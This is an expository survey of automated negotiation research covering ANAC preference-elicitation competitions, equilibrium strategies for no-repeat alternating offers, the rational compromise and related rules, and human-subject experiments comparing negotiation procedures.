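The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), a yearly contest that began in 2010, tested such methods. *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020) describes a league in which each agent received a ranking of some of the possible deals. The organisers scored each agent on a full utility function it never saw. The winner averaged 0.76 out of 1. The organisers concluded that agents could reconstruct enough of the hidden function from a partial ranking, and made the next year's task harder by penalising agents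 for requesting information.

Under the 2020 rules (ANAC, 2020), the partial ranking always included the best and the worst deal. An agent could ask its simulated user where another deal belonged, but each request lowered its final score. Yildirim, Sunman and Aydoğan (2023), in *AhBuNe Agent*, report that the four scenarios had between 36 and 3,072 possible deals and that agents received rankings of 10 to 75 of them. The penalty was 0.01 or 0.001 per request. An answer gave more information than a single pairwise comparison because it could place a new deal within the entire ranking. A person might need 7 pairwise comparisons to place a deal in a list of 75.

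| Finalist | Average utility | Average cost of questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AhBuNe Agent | 0.6623 | 0.0070 | 0.6554 |
| Hamming Agent | 0.6484 | 0 | 0.6484 |
| Shine Agent | 0.6591 | 0.0187 | 0.6404 |
| AgentKT | 0.6640 | 0.0304 | 0.6336 |
| ANGELparty | 0.6096 | 0 | 0.6096 |

The winner, AhBuNe Agent, aimed to spend no more than 0.05 on questions in any negotiation. If the initial ranking was very short, it asked some questions before the talks. It saved others for the last 2 per cent of the talks, when it asked about deals that the other side had already offered and would therefore probably accept.

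AgentKT had the highest average utility but came fourth because asking the user questions lowered its score. Ninagawa, Mohammad and Greenwald (2021), in *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League*, explain how it chose its questions. It took the user's best deal, replaced the value of one issue with the value from the worst deal, and asked where the new deal ranked. It repeated this for each issue and took the one whose change lowered the ranking most to be the most important. It then asked about three more deals that it planned to offer. AgentKT asked the same number of questions however much the initial ranking already contained.

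Two of the five finalists asked no questions, and one of them came second. Ninagawa and colleagues infer that the initial rankings already contained enough information to do well, though they don't expect this to hold in general. The finalists also differed in how they made and accepted offers, so we can't tell from the table how much any agent gained from its questions. The conditions also favoured estimation, because the hidden utilities were additive and the simulated users never made mistakes.

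A 2019 student tournament at the University of Southampton had a similar design, with a high and a low penalty for asking questions. In *Ava*, Ball, De Hauwere and De Vries (2019) used the linear programming method of Tsimpoukis and colleagues. Their agent finished in the top five and reached agreement in 99.4 per cent of its negotiations, with an average utility of 0.86. Its median utility was 0.98 in the smallest scenario, with 243 possible deals, and 0.82 in the largest, with 15,625.

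ANAC turned to other problems in 2021, when it gave the agents a utility function again. Under the rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2024* (2023), each agent also received the other side's utility function.

### Whether rankings are more reliable than ratings

Much of this work assumes that people find it easier to compare outcomes than to assign them numbers. Aydoğan holds that numbers are an unnatural way for people to express preferences. *Preference Learning in Automated Negotiation Using Gaussian Uncertainty Models* (Leahu, Kaisers and Baarslag, 2019) adds that numerical values are rarely available and less consistent over time than ordinal preferences, and cites work by Kingsley and Brown on paired comparisons. The assumption is plausible, but the simulations and competitions above do not test it, because software answered all the questions.

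A can rate seven cities in seven answers, while ranking them by pairwise comparison can take 13. The agent could use the ratings only to order the cities, and ask a follow-up question about any two cities with equal or nearly equal ratings.

Language models can also collect preferences in conversation, as in the interviews for Anthropic's Project Deal. The agent then has to turn a remark such as "somewhere warm, but not too far" into a ranking of seven cities, and it may misread what A meant. Asking A to compare a few cities directly at the end of the interview would give A a chance to correct any mistakes in the ranking.

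### How errors affect the guarantee

Suppose the reported ranking puts every outcome within e places of its true position. If the agent can secure an outcome with a reported rank of g or better, the true rank of that outcome is at worst g + e, or last if the list has fewer than g + e outcomes. For example, an outcome from the reported top four has a true rank of at worst 4 + e in a long enough list.

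For example, if A's reported ranking swaps Tokyo and New York, e is 1. The agent will refuse Tokyo and may accept New York, A's true fifth choice. If the ranking instead swaps Paris and Los Angeles, e is also 1, but the guarantee doesn't change because both cities are still in the top four. The only harm is that the agent proposes Los Angeles before Paris.

A single wrong answer can move a city several places in the ranking. Suppose the agent has correctly ranked the other six cities and must now place Rome. It first asks A to compare Rome with London, and A picks Rome by mistake. It then asks about Rome and Los Angeles, and A correctly picks Los Angeles. The agent therefore puts Rome third, four places too high, and Tokyo drops to fifth. The agent will now refuse Tokyo and accept Rome, A's last choice, so A no longer has any guarantee.

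Only a mistake that moves an outcome across the boundary can do this kind of damage, so before the talks begin, the agent can show A the four cities it would accept and the three it would refuse. A would probably notice Rome among the accepted cities, even without checking the exact order.

On long lists, a ranking can score well on overall accuracy and still contain large errors. Tsimpoukis and colleagues measure accuracy with Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical. With 7,203 outcomes, a correlation of 0.99 corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 294 places, or 4 per cent of the list. But the guarantee depends on the largest error, which may be much bigger.

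### Ties, gaps and changes of mind

Ties do not weaken the guarantee. If A likes Tokyo and New York equally, A's agent can put either one in the refusable set, and the deal will still be at least as good for A as Tokyo. But an arbitrary choice between tied outcomes can be bad for B. Suppose A likes Paris and London equally, B prefers London, and A's agent proposes Paris. If B's agent accepts, the deal is inefficient, because London would have been better for B and no worse for A. A's agent can't prevent this without knowing B's ranking, but it can record the tie and accept either city if B's agent proposes it.

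The agent may know enough to act even when the ranking is incomplete. An outcome is certainly in the guaranteed set if the agent knows of at least as many worse outcomes as it has refusals. The agent can also put off questions until it needs the answers. Suppose A has ranked the top five cities but has not yet considered Buenos Aires or Rome. If B's agent proposes Buenos Aires, A's agent can ask whether A would prefer Tokyo. If A would, at least four cities are better than Buenos Aires, and the agent can refuse it without asking about Rome. If A prefers Buenos Aires, the agent may have to ask about Rome too.

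Preferences can also change during the talks, for instance when A learns something new about a city. The agent should then rank the remaining outcomes again and plan to refuse as many from the bottom as it has refusals left, since it can't recover those it has used. Suppose B's agent refuses Paris in round 1, and A's agent refuses New York in round 2. A then learns that a trade fair has filled every good hotel in Tokyo, and moves Tokyo to last place. Five cities remain, and A's agent has two refusals left, enough to block Tokyo and Rome, so A is sure of Buenos Aires or better. If A had known about the trade fair from the start, A would have been sure of New York or better, but the agent has already refused New York.

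## Playing when both rankings are known

When each agent knows both principals' full rankings, it can predict how the other agent will answer any proposal. For this case, Hazon and colleagues give one strategy for proposing and one for responding, and prove that together they form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

### The proposing and responding strategies

An agent whose turn it is to propose takes these steps:

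1. Work out how many refusals each party has left. With n outcomes remaining, the responding party has n/2 and the proposing party has (n − 1)/2, both rounded down.
2. Find each party's refusable set by taking that many outcomes from the bottom of its ranking of the remaining outcomes.
3. If the two sets overlap, propose any outcome from the overlap.
4. If they don't overlap, propose the remaining outcome that the counterparty likes least.

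The responding agent takes these steps:

1. Find the outcome that a refusal would lead to. To do this, assume that from the next round on, both agents propose by the steps above and refuse everything until one outcome is left.
2. Accept the current proposal if it is at least as good for the agent's own principal as that outcome. Otherwise, refuse it.

An agent that follows these steps always proposes something the other side will refuse, and often something its own principal dislikes too. It does this to make the other side use up its refusals. When A's agent opens with New York, B's agent must either use a refusal or accept B's last choice. A's agent still has three refusals but now needs only two of them, for Buenos Aires and Rome, so it can use the third to block Tokyo.

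The table shows the whole negotiation when A's agent goes first. The responding agent refuses every proposal until round 7.

| Round | Proposer | A can block | B can block | Neither can block | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | New York, Buenos Aires, Rome | Buenos Aires, Rome, New York | Paris, Los Angeles, London, Tokyo | New York |
| 2 | B | Tokyo, Buenos Aires, Rome | Buenos Aires, Rome | Paris, Los Angeles, London | Buenos Aires |
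| 3 | A | Tokyo, Rome | Los Angeles, Rome | Paris, London | Rome |
| 4 | B | London, Tokyo | Los Angeles | Paris | Tokyo |
| 5 | A | London | Los Angeles | Paris | Los Angeles |
| 6 | B | London | none | Paris | London |
| 7 | A | none | none | Paris | Paris |

If A's agent goes first, it proposes two of the three unwanted cities and B's agent proposes one. A's agent can therefore refuse the next two cities up A's ranking, Tokyo and London, while B's agent can refuse only the next one up B's, Los Angeles, so the deal is Paris. If B's agent goes first, it proposes two of the unwanted cities and can refuse both Los Angeles and Paris. A's agent can then refuse only Tokyo, and the deal is London.

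The agents don't have to play all seven rounds. By round 4, Paris is the only city that neither side can block, so B's agent could propose it and A's agent would accept, since Paris is A's favourite. The same shortcut works on any list once the overlap is gone. A party that refused the one jointly acceptable outcome would end up with something from its own refusable set, because the other side could block everything else. The equilibrium result is unique, but the agents can reach it in several ways.

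### Why A's agent should not open with Paris

The next table shows why A's agent waits before proposing A's favourite city. It gives the deal that follows each possible opening if both agents play as well as they can from then on.

| A's agent opens with | B's agent | Deal |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | refuses | London |
| Los Angeles | refuses | London |
| London | accepts | London |
| Tokyo | accepts | Tokyo |
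| New York, Buenos Aires or Rome | refuses | Paris |

If A's agent opens with Paris, B's agent can refuse and still get London, which B prefers. A's agent can get Paris only by opening with an unwanted city. Similarly, if B's agent went first and opened with Tokyo, A's agent would refuse and the deal would be Paris instead of London.

These openings are risky because A's agent is proposing a city from its own refusable set. If B's agent accepts New York, whether by mistake or because A's agent has the wrong ranking for B, A gets its fifth choice instead of the top-four city it was guaranteed. An agent that negotiates with people faces this risk, since people do depart from equilibrium strategies. The strategy allows any order within the overlap, so A's agent can reduce the risk by choosing its opening carefully. New York is the best of the three because A dislikes it least and B dislikes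 it most.

An agent that proposes only deals in its guaranteed set avoids this risk, but the table shows that the best deal it can expect from a well-informed counterparty is London, two places below Paris.

### Why neither side gains by departing

The proof starts from the fact that the number of jointly acceptable outcomes is always one more than the number of outcomes the two refusable sets share. So once the refusable sets share no outcomes, exactly one outcome is jointly acceptable.

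The overlap eventually runs out because the list gets shorter every round. When two outcomes remain, the proposer has no refusals left, so the refusable sets cannot overlap. Once the overlap is empty, each agent proposes the outcome that the other likes least. The other agent uses a refusal on an outcome it would have blocked anyway, so the refusable sets otherwise stay the same. The one jointly acceptable outcome therefore remains until the last round.

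This also explains why the result is efficient. For every outcome other than the final deal, the party that refused it likes it less than the deal, so no other outcome can be better for one party and at least as good for the other.

Hazon and colleagues show by induction on the number of outcomes that neither agent can do better. The claim is easy to check for two outcomes. Suppose it holds for every list of n − 1 outcomes. With n outcomes, a refusal leaves n − 1, so the responding agent knows what it would get by refusing. It cannot do better than to accept any proposal at least as good as that.

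The proof is harder for the proposing agent. It uses an outcome's distance from a party's refusable set, which is the number of places the set must grow to include that outcome. At the start, London's distance is 2 for A and 3 for B, while Paris's is 4 for A and 2 for B. Each time an agent proposes an outcome from the overlap and the other side refuses it, the proposer's refusable set extends one place higher. When A's agent goes first, A's set grows by two places and includes London, while B's grows by one and does not reach Paris.

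Suppose the proposer could get a better deal with a different proposal. If the responder refused that proposal, the original deal would have to move at least two places closer to the proposer's refusable set in a single round. That is impossible, because removing one outcome moves any other by at most one place. If the responder accepted it, the inequalities imply that the proposer would like the accepted outcome less than the original deal.

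The strategies are also quick to compute. To choose a response, an agent using them only has to simulate one course of play to the end. Searching every possible course of the negotiation would take at least 2^m operations for m outcomes, or more than a million for 20 outcomes.

### When proposing first hurts

Going first helps each party in the seven-city example, but it hurts each party in an example by Hazon and colleagues with six outcomes, o1 to o6, and two parties, p1 and p2.

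| Place | p1's ranking | p2's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | o6 | o1 |
| 2 | o5 | o3 |
| 3 | o4 | o2 |
| 4 | o3 | o6 |
| 5 | o2 | o4 |
| 6 | o1 | o5 |

If p1 goes first, it has two refusals and can block o1 and o2, while p2 has three and can block o4, o5 and o6. These sets don't overlap, so only o3 is left. The agents take turns proposing o5, o1, o4, o2 and o6, each refuses the other's proposals, and they settle on o3.

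If p2 goes first, p1 has the third refusal and can use it to block o3. p2 can then block only o4 and o5, so the deal is o6. Going first therefore gets p1 its fourth choice instead of its first, and gets p2 an outcome two places lower in its ranking than it would get by going second.

The length of the list explains the difference, because it determines who makes the last refusal, when two outcomes remain. If the list has an odd number of outcomes, the party that went first makes that refusal. Otherwise the other party does. Whenever the order of play affects the deal, the party with the last refusal gets the outcome it prefers.

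### The rational compromise

The order of play matters only for some pairs of rankings. The rational compromise, a rule that involves no bargaining, identifies these pairs. Kıbrıs and Sertel (2007) study this rule in *Bargaining over a finite set of alternatives*. It searches down both rankings for a common outcome. In the retreat example, the search goes as follows.

| Places searched | From A's ranking | From B's ranking | In both |
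|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris | Tokyo | none |
| 2 | Paris, Los Angeles | Tokyo, London | none |
| 3 | Paris, Los Angeles, London | Tokyo, London, Paris | Paris, London |

The rule returns Paris and London, the two cities that the agents can reach in equilibrium. It never returns more than two outcomes, because each step adds one outcome from each ranking, and any outcome that then appears in both for the first time must be one of the two just added.

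Equivalently, the rule selects the outcomes that give the worse-off party the best possible place, which is third in the retreat example. "Rational" refers to a preliminary step that removes any outcome either party considers worse than no deal. That step changes nothing in the retreat example.

Hazon and colleagues prove that the equilibrium deal is always one of the outcomes the rule returns. If the overlap has run out and n outcomes remain, the deal will be the only outcome in both guaranteed sets.

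- If n is odd, the two guaranteed sets are the same size. A search down both rankings must find the deal before it finds any other common outcome.
- If n is even, the proposer's guaranteed set is one place longer than the responder's. The search may have to go one place further down the responder's ranking, and that extra place can bring in one other common outcome. The deal is still among those the search finds.

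The outcomes the agents discarded earlier make no difference because they were all too low in both rankings for the search to reach.

If the rule returns one outcome, that outcome is the deal no matter who goes first. If it returns two, the party with the last refusal gets the one it prefers, so tossing a coin to decide who goes first gives each compromise an equal chance. With either compromise, the worse-off party gets an outcome at the same place in its own ranking.

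If we fix A's ranking and go through all 5,040 rankings that B might have, the rule returns two cities for 828 of them, so the first move matters in about one case in six. In 4,464 of the 5,040 cases, both parties get one of their top three choices. Without knowing the other's ranking, each could guarantee only one of its top four. Real rankings are not spread evenly over all the possibilities, so these counts are only a rough indication.

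### Fallback bargaining and Bucklin voting

Other researchers had already studied the same downward search under different names. According to Kıbrıs and Sertel, Leonid Hurwicz and Murat Sertel proposed it in 1997 as the Kant-Rawls social compromise, and Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour analysed it in 2001 as fallback bargaining. Both versions search the whole list, including outcomes that one party considers worse than no deal.

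The search is also a special case of Bucklin voting, which first counts each voter's first choice. If no candidate has a majority, the second choices are added, then the third, and so on. With two voters, a majority means both of them, so the count stops at the first candidate who appears on both lists. Hazon and colleagues point out that two voters can therefore reach a Bucklin winner through no-repeat alternating offers, without anyone to count the votes.

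Kıbrıs and Sertel wrote that the rule's relevance to real bargaining would depend on whether self-interested parties could arrive at it through a realistic game, and they left the search for such games to future work. Hazon and colleagues believe they were the first to find one. Echenique and Núñez credit Anbarci's 1993 paper because it introduced a procedure that leads to a compromise of this kind.

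A central authority that applied the rule directly would have to ask both parties for their rankings, and Kıbrıs and Sertel note that a party can gain by lying. Agents that learn each other's rankings by asking have the same problem. Suppose A's agent goes first and B claims to rank Buenos Aires third, ahead of Paris. London is then the only city in both parties' top three. If A's agent believes the claim and B's agent acts as if it were true, they agree on London instead of Paris. The equilibrium strategies are safe only if the agents have a more reliable source for the rankings than each other's claims.

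### How the deal responds to new options

Kıbrıs and Sertel show that when both parties prefer every outcome to no deal, the rational compromise is the only rule with all of the following properties. It treats the parties alike, ignores what the outcomes are called, and always selects efficient outcomes. It is also monotonic, meaning that if the list gains only outcomes that both parties prefer to the current result, both end up better off. Finally, suppose the parties' least-preferred selected outcomes are in the same place in their own rankings. If one party then moves its favourite selected outcome further up, and its other selected outcomes still rank above exactly the same alternatives as before, the result stays the same.

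The equilibrium deal is efficient and monotonic too, but the procedure treats the parties differently when the first proposer is fixed. Suppose B's agent goes first, so the deal is London. Someone then suggests Lisbon, which A ranks just above London and B ranks between Tokyo and London. Lisbon is now A's third choice and B's second. It is the only compromise, and both colleagues prefer it to London.

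Monotonicity does not protect a party that prefers the current deal to the new option. If A's agent goes first, the deal without Lisbon is Paris. Adding Lisbon changes the deal to Lisbon, so A gets its third choice instead of its first. A would therefore welcome adding Lisbon if B's agent went first, but oppose it if A's own agent did.

### Very long lists and the equal area rule

Anbarci showed that on very long lists, under certain conditions, the equilibrium deal approaches the one selected by the equal area rule. The rule uses a graph of every possible pair of utilities, with A's utility on one axis, B's on the other, and no agreement at the origin. It selects the efficient deal where a straight line from the origin divides the set of possible pairs into two equal areas.

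The straight line also cuts the rectangle between the origin and the deal into two equal triangles. Removing them leaves the pairs that A prefers to the deal on one side and the pairs that B prefers to it on the other, so these two areas are also equal. If the outcomes are spread evenly over the set, equal areas contain about equal numbers of outcomes. The rule therefore picks a deal that has about the same place in both rankings, as does the rational compromise when the list is long and the outcomes are evenly spread.

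For example, suppose A's and B's utilities can be any two non-negative numbers that add up to at most 1. The equal area rule gives each party 0.5. A quarter of the possible pairs are better for A than this deal, and another quarter are better for B. With 1,000 outcomes spread evenly over the set, each party would get about its 250th choice, whereas its refusals alone would guarantee it only about its 500th.

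This depends on the utilities being evenly spread. Most of the 1,000 outcomes are inefficient, and each party can offer the ones it dislikes to draw refusals from the other. If the list contained only efficient outcomes, the rankings would be exact opposites and each party would get about its 500th choice. The utilities in a real list of cities or job candidates may not be evenly spread, and the parties can't tell from the rankings whether they are.

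Under these conditions, the details of the procedure also matter less. Anbarci found that alternate strikes and two other turn-taking procedures have the same limit. On short lists, the rules can select different outcomes. Kıbrıs and Sertel describe a version of the equal area rule for finite lists that selects the efficient outcomes for which the parties' places are closest. In the retreat example, it selects only London, where the places differ by one, and not Paris, where they differ by two.

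### The multimatum and other short procedures

No-repeat alternating offers can take as many rounds as there are outcomes, so it cannot handle a continuous range of policies. The multimatum of Echenique and Núñez handles such a range in at most three moves. One party offers a set of outcomes, and the other either picks from it or replies with a set at least as large, from which the first party must pick.

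Suppose the possible policies are the points from 0 to 1. The first party wants 0, the second wants 1, and a set's size is its length. If the first party offers a set of length s, the second party's best reply is the interval from 1 − s to 1, from which the first party will pick 1 − s. The first party's best offer of that length is the interval from 0 to s, from which the second party would pick s.

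The second party takes the larger of s and 1 − s. It can answer a short offer with a short reply in its own favour, and a long offer gives it too much choice. The first party therefore does best by setting s to one half, and the result is the midpoint.

Echenique and Núñez prove that the equilibrium results of the multimatum are exactly their compromise policies, which maximize the lower of the two parties' scores. This is the rational compromise, but with scores measured as shares of the range instead of places on a list. At these policies, the two parties' scores are always equal and at least one half. If the second party's ideal policy moves from 1 to ½, the compromise moves from ½ to ⅓, and both parties prefer it to two thirds of the range.

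The theorem's assumptions differ from those for the finite procedure in several ways.

| | No-repeat alternating offers | Multimatum |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | a finite list | a continuous range with no gaps |
| Size of a set | not needed | an agreed measure that gives no weight to any single policy |
| Indifference | no ties | ties allowed if the policies tied with any given one have no weight |
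| Extra condition | both parties prefer every outcome to no deal | at a compromise, each party prefers some policy close by |
| Knowledge | each party knows the other's ranking | each party knows the other's preferences |

Neither procedure requires the person who sets up the talks to know what the parties want, and both bind the parties to a result. Echenique and Núñez suggest adding an outside option to the multimatum but leave that version for later work.

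The continuous range removes the effect of going first. When the theorem's conditions hold, there may still be several compromises, but each party is indifferent among them. With a list of cities, the two compromises can be quite different for both parties because no city lies between them.

Shorter procedures also exist for finite lists. *Compromising on compromise rules* (Barberà and Coelho, 2022) proposes three in which one party draws up a shortlist and the other chooses from it. *Mechanisms to Appoint Arbitrator Panels or Sets of Judges by Compromise* (Barberà and Coelho, 2024) extends a procedure that Hervé Moulin first proposed for choosing a single outcome. One party sets the length of the shortlist, and the other then decides who will write it and who will choose from it.

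Suppose A's agent moves first and asks for a shortlist of five cities. B's agent decides to write the list and offers London, Tokyo, New York, Buenos Aires and Rome. A's agent picks London. It could not get A a better city by asking for a list of a different length. If B's agent moves first, the deal is Paris. The second mover has an advantage, but Barberà and Coelho show that the advantage matters only when there are two compromises.

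Working backwards through the moves also gives the result when the agents use the multimatum for the seven cities.

| Procedure | Most moves or rounds | Deal if A goes first | Deal if B goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-repeat alternating offers | 7 rounds | Paris | London |
| Moulin's shortlist procedure | 4 moves | London | Paris |
| Multimatum with seven cities | 3 moves | London | Paris |

All three procedures lead to one of the two compromises, but on this list each agent would want to go first in alternating offers and second in the other two.

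## Tests with human negotiators

Equilibrium play is demanding for people. To get Paris, A must look ahead to the end of the talks and open with a city that neither colleague wants. Hazon and colleagues tested whether people bargain this way and whether an agent that does so gets better deals from people.

The researchers recruited 150 people, with an average age of 24, through notices on a platform that computer science undergraduates at their universities use. The participants logged in from their own computers, read about the company retreat and took a quiz on the rules. The researchers randomly assigned 100 of them to bargain in pairs and the other 50 to bargain with an agent that followed the equilibrium strategies. They didn't tell anyone whether the other side was a person and gave no advice on how to negotiate.

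Each participant negotiated over the same seven cities ten times, with a different pair of rankings each time. These ten instances came in random order and ranged from identical rankings to exact opposites. Participants could always see both rankings. Instance 3 is the example of A and B.

The article is inconsistent about the number of negotiations. The main text gives 1,500 for each half of the experiment, while a footnote describes 50 pairs and 50 individuals with ten instances each, or 500 per half. The published results cover 462 negotiations between people and 478 with the agent. These totals fit the footnote, because Hazon and colleagues discarded fewer than 10 per cent of the negotiations, those in which someone took less than 1 second or more than 100 seconds to reply. Instances 1 and 6 have the same rankings as printed, so there may have been only nine different pairs of rankings.

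### The deals people reached

The table shows how many negotiations ended in the equilibrium deal. In three instances, the rational compromise also returns a second city, and the last column shows how many negotiations ended in a deal on that city.

| Instance | Equilibrium deal | Between people | With the agent | Other compromise (between people, with the agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | London | 23 of 50 | 41 of 49 | none |
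| 2 | New York | 30 of 48 | 41 of 48 | none |
| 3 | Paris | 14 of 39 | 18 of 46 | London (18, 14) |
| 4 | Buenos Aires | 30 of 46 | 10 of 47 | none |
| 5 | Paris | 37 of 49 | 46 of 48 | none |
| 6 | London | 25 of 45 | 45 of 49 | none |
| 7 | Tokyo | 30 of 47 | 39 of 44 | none |
| 8 | New York | 12 of 43 | 13 of 48 | Los Angeles (19, 27) |
| 9 | Rome | 20 of 46 | 20 of 50 | Tokyo (19, 22) |
| 10 | London | 40 of 49 | 46 of 49 | none |

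When people negotiated with each other, the equilibrium deal was the most common one in eight of the ten instances and made up more than half of the deals in six. When people negotiated with the agent, it was the most common in seven instances according to the counts in Hazon and colleagues' paper, although they report six. The seventh is instance 3, where 18 deals were for Paris, the equilibrium deal, and 14 were for London. Over all ten instances, 56 per cent of the deals between people and 67 per cent of those with the agent were equilibrium deals.

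In instance 3, 18 of the 39 pairs of people chose London, 14 chose Paris, three chose Tokyo, three chose Los Angeles and one chose Buenos Aires. Thirty-five of the deals were efficient, and every pair except the one that chose Buenos Aires picked one of the four cities that both sides like.

People sometimes missed the best deal even when both sides had the same preferences. In instance 2, both sides ranked all seven cities in the same order, with New York first, but 18 of the 48 pairs chose another city. Carelessness or a misunderstanding of the rules seems a more likely explanation than strategy.

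Many people also settled for less than the rules guaranteed them. In 100 of the 462 negotiations between people, at least one side got a city outside its top four. Of these 100 deals, 47 came from instances 1 and 6, where the two sides rank the cities in exactly opposite order. London, which both sides rank fourth, is therefore the only city in both top fours.

### Fairness or foresight

The results don't show that people reasoned backwards from the last round. The rational compromise ranks as high as possible for the worse-off party, so two people who compare rankings and look for a fair deal will often settle on the equilibrium city without reasoning that way.

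The two explanations, foresight and a search for a fair deal, predict different outcomes when there are two compromises. If both sides play strategically and the list has seven cities, the first proposer gets the compromise it prefers. Fairness alone gives no reason to choose one compromise over the other. In instances 3, 8 and 9, the first proposer's preferred compromise was also its favourite city on the whole list. When people negotiated with each other, 46 deals were for that city and 56 for the other compromise. Going first therefore brought no visible advantage, which fits a search for a fair deal better than foresight, though the evidence comes from only three instances.

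When people negotiated with each other, fewer than 20 per cent of proposals in any instance followed the equilibrium strategy, while more than 60 per cent of responses did. Negotiations took 2.2 offers on average, compared with the seven they would take if both sides followed the equilibrium strategies. Hazon and colleagues suggest that people recognised the equilibrium city as a desirable outcome and took a shortcut by proposing it early.

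Negotiations with the agent took 4.7 offers on average, because the agent began with cities that people usually refused. People's proposals also moved closer to the strategy, with more than 35 per cent following it in eight of the ten instances. Hazon and colleagues think people may have retaliated by making unattractive proposals. The length of the talks could also explain the change, since people who have already proposed their favourites have only less attractive cities left. People showed no sign of learning the strategy as they played more rounds.

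### What the agent gained

Hazon and colleagues compared the agent's average result in each instance with that of the people who had the same role and ranking in the other half of the experiment. The agent did significantly better in seven of the ten instances, by 0.3 to 1.1 places in the ranking. There was no significant difference in the other three. Averages calculated from the published counts give a somewhat smaller maximum advantage, about 0.9 places in instance 8.

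In instance 2, where the two sides had identical rankings, the agent reached New York more often than people did, and the person on the other side benefited as much as the agent.

In instance 3, the agent had B's ranking and the person went first. Tokyo, B's favourite, was the result in 11 of 46 negotiations with the agent and 3 of 39 between people. But London, B's second choice, was less common with the agent, and two people accepted New York, B's last choice. The average result for B improved only from 2.5 to 2.4, while the average for A worsened from 2.4 to 2.6.

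Instance 4 shows how the agent could profit from a mistake. The rankings were as follows.

| Place | Person's ranking | Agent's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buenos Aires | London |
| 2 | New York | Buenos Aires |
| 3 | London | Los Angeles |
| 4 | Los Angeles | New York |
| 5 | Tokyo | Paris |
| 6 | Rome | Tokyo |
| 7 | Paris | Rome |

The agent first proposed Tokyo, which most people refused. Those who refused then had to propose one of the other six cities. The following results assume that both sides play as well as they can from that point.

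| Person proposes | Agent | Deal |
|---|---|---|
| Buenos Aires | refuses | London |
| New York | refuses | London |
| London | accepts | London |
| Los Angeles, Rome or Paris | refuses | Buenos Aires |

About a quarter of the participants proposed Buenos Aires, their favourite. The agent refused, which removed the city from the list. Among the five remaining cities, London was the agent's first choice and the participant's second, and no other city was in the top two for both, so the agent could secure London. To get Buenos Aires, the participant should have proposed a city such as Paris instead.

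This mistake can explain only about 12 of the 29 negotiations that ended in London. An early proposal of New York or London would have had the same effect, and mistakes in later rounds could have had it too.

The agent's method also led to some deals that the agent ranked low. In six of the 47 negotiations in instance 4, the person accepted the agent's opening proposal of Tokyo, which was the agent's sixth choice. Over the ten instances, 31 of the 478 negotiations with the agent ended in a city outside its top four. The agent would not have accepted such a city itself, so each time the person must have accepted a city that the agent had proposed expecting a refusal.

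Instance 9 had eight of these deals, including four on Paris, the agent's last choice and the person's third. The agent's average result in that instance was 2.2, slightly worse than the 2.0 people achieved in the same role. An agent that used the equilibrium strategy only to answer proposals, and never proposed a city outside its top four, would have avoided all 31 of these deals, though it might have done worse in other negotiations.

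The agent's overall success was unusual. Hazon and colleagues cite earlier experiments with other procedures in which equilibrium-following agents did badly against people, although one such agent did well in a three-player market. They attribute this agent's success mainly to the procedure, because people have little reason to accept the unattractive opening proposals and the deal the agent is working towards usually looks fair to them.

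### Paid tests of four procedures

De Clippel and colleagues reported a human study of no-repeat alternating offers in their 2012 working paper, although Hazon and colleagues later described their own experiment as the first. De Clippel and colleagues paid 304 undergraduates at New York University to choose among five options under one of four procedures, and 72 of the students used no-repeat alternating offers.

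Each student played 40 rounds, ten with each of four pairs of rankings. In each round, a student earned $1.00 for a deal on their first choice, 75 cents for their second, and so on down to nothing for their last. They also received $10 for taking part.

| Pair of rankings | First party | Second party | Compromises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d, e | e, d, c, b, a | c |
| 2 | a, b, c, d, e | b, a, c, d, e | a and b |
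| 3 | a, b, c, d, e | c, b, a, d, e | b |
| 4 | a, b, c, d, e | e, c, a, b, d | a and c |

De Clippel and colleagues counted a deal as bad if it was inefficient or gave either party less than its middle choice. With five options, the middle choice is also the worst result a party has to accept in no-repeat alternating offers. The next table gives the percentage of bad deals for each pair of rankings, with a random choice among the five options for comparison.

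| Procedure | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto-rank | 27 | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Alternate strikes | 16 | 17 | 4 | 17 |
| No-repeat alternating offers | 13 | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| Shortlisting | 18 | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| Random choice | 80 | 60 | 40 | 60 |

For all four pairs of rankings, no-repeat alternating offers produced fewer bad deals than veto-rank, the simultaneous procedure that arbitration agencies commonly use. The difference was statistically significant for the first three pairs. Compared with shortlisting, no-repeat alternating offers did significantly better with the third pair and significantly worse with the fourth, so neither procedure was better overall.

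These students protected their guarantees much better than the students in the retreat experiment did. When the rankings were exact opposites, 13 per cent of the deals gave someone less than the guarantee, compared with 54 per cent in instance 1 of the retreat experiment and 44 per cent in instance 6. The New York students had fewer options to consider, earned money from good deals and played each pair of rankings ten times. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these differences mattered most.

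Practice did help in New York, where, for three of the four pairs of rankings, students who were given the pair late in the session followed backward induction significantly more often than those who were given it early. The ten negotiations in the retreat experiment may have been too few to show such an effect.

### Retaliation

People also punished each other more often under some procedures than others. With the second pair of rankings, the parties agree on everything except the order of a and b. In alternate strikes, the first party can get a by striking b, the other party's favourite. When a student struck the other's favourite while both a and b were still on the list, the other student retaliated 18 per cent of the time by striking the first student's favourite, which left both worse off. Perhaps to avoid retaliation, a third of the students who went first did not strike the other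 side's favourite.

In no-repeat alternating offers, refusing the other side's favourite removes it from the list, just as striking it would, but only 2 per cent of the pairs seemed to retaliate or try to avoid retaliation. De Clippel and colleagues suggest that people take a refusal less personally than a strike because they think it fair to refuse a greedy proposal.

Shortlisting caused trouble with the third pair of rankings, where b is an obvious compromise because both parties rank it second. The first party can do better by leaving b out and offering a, d and e. The other party's best choice is then a, which pays the first party $1.00 and the other party 50 cents. But 19 per cent of the students who received such a list chose d or e instead, giving up at least 25 cents to deny the first party its dollar. The 42 per cent of first parties who included b in their shortlist avoided this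 problem.

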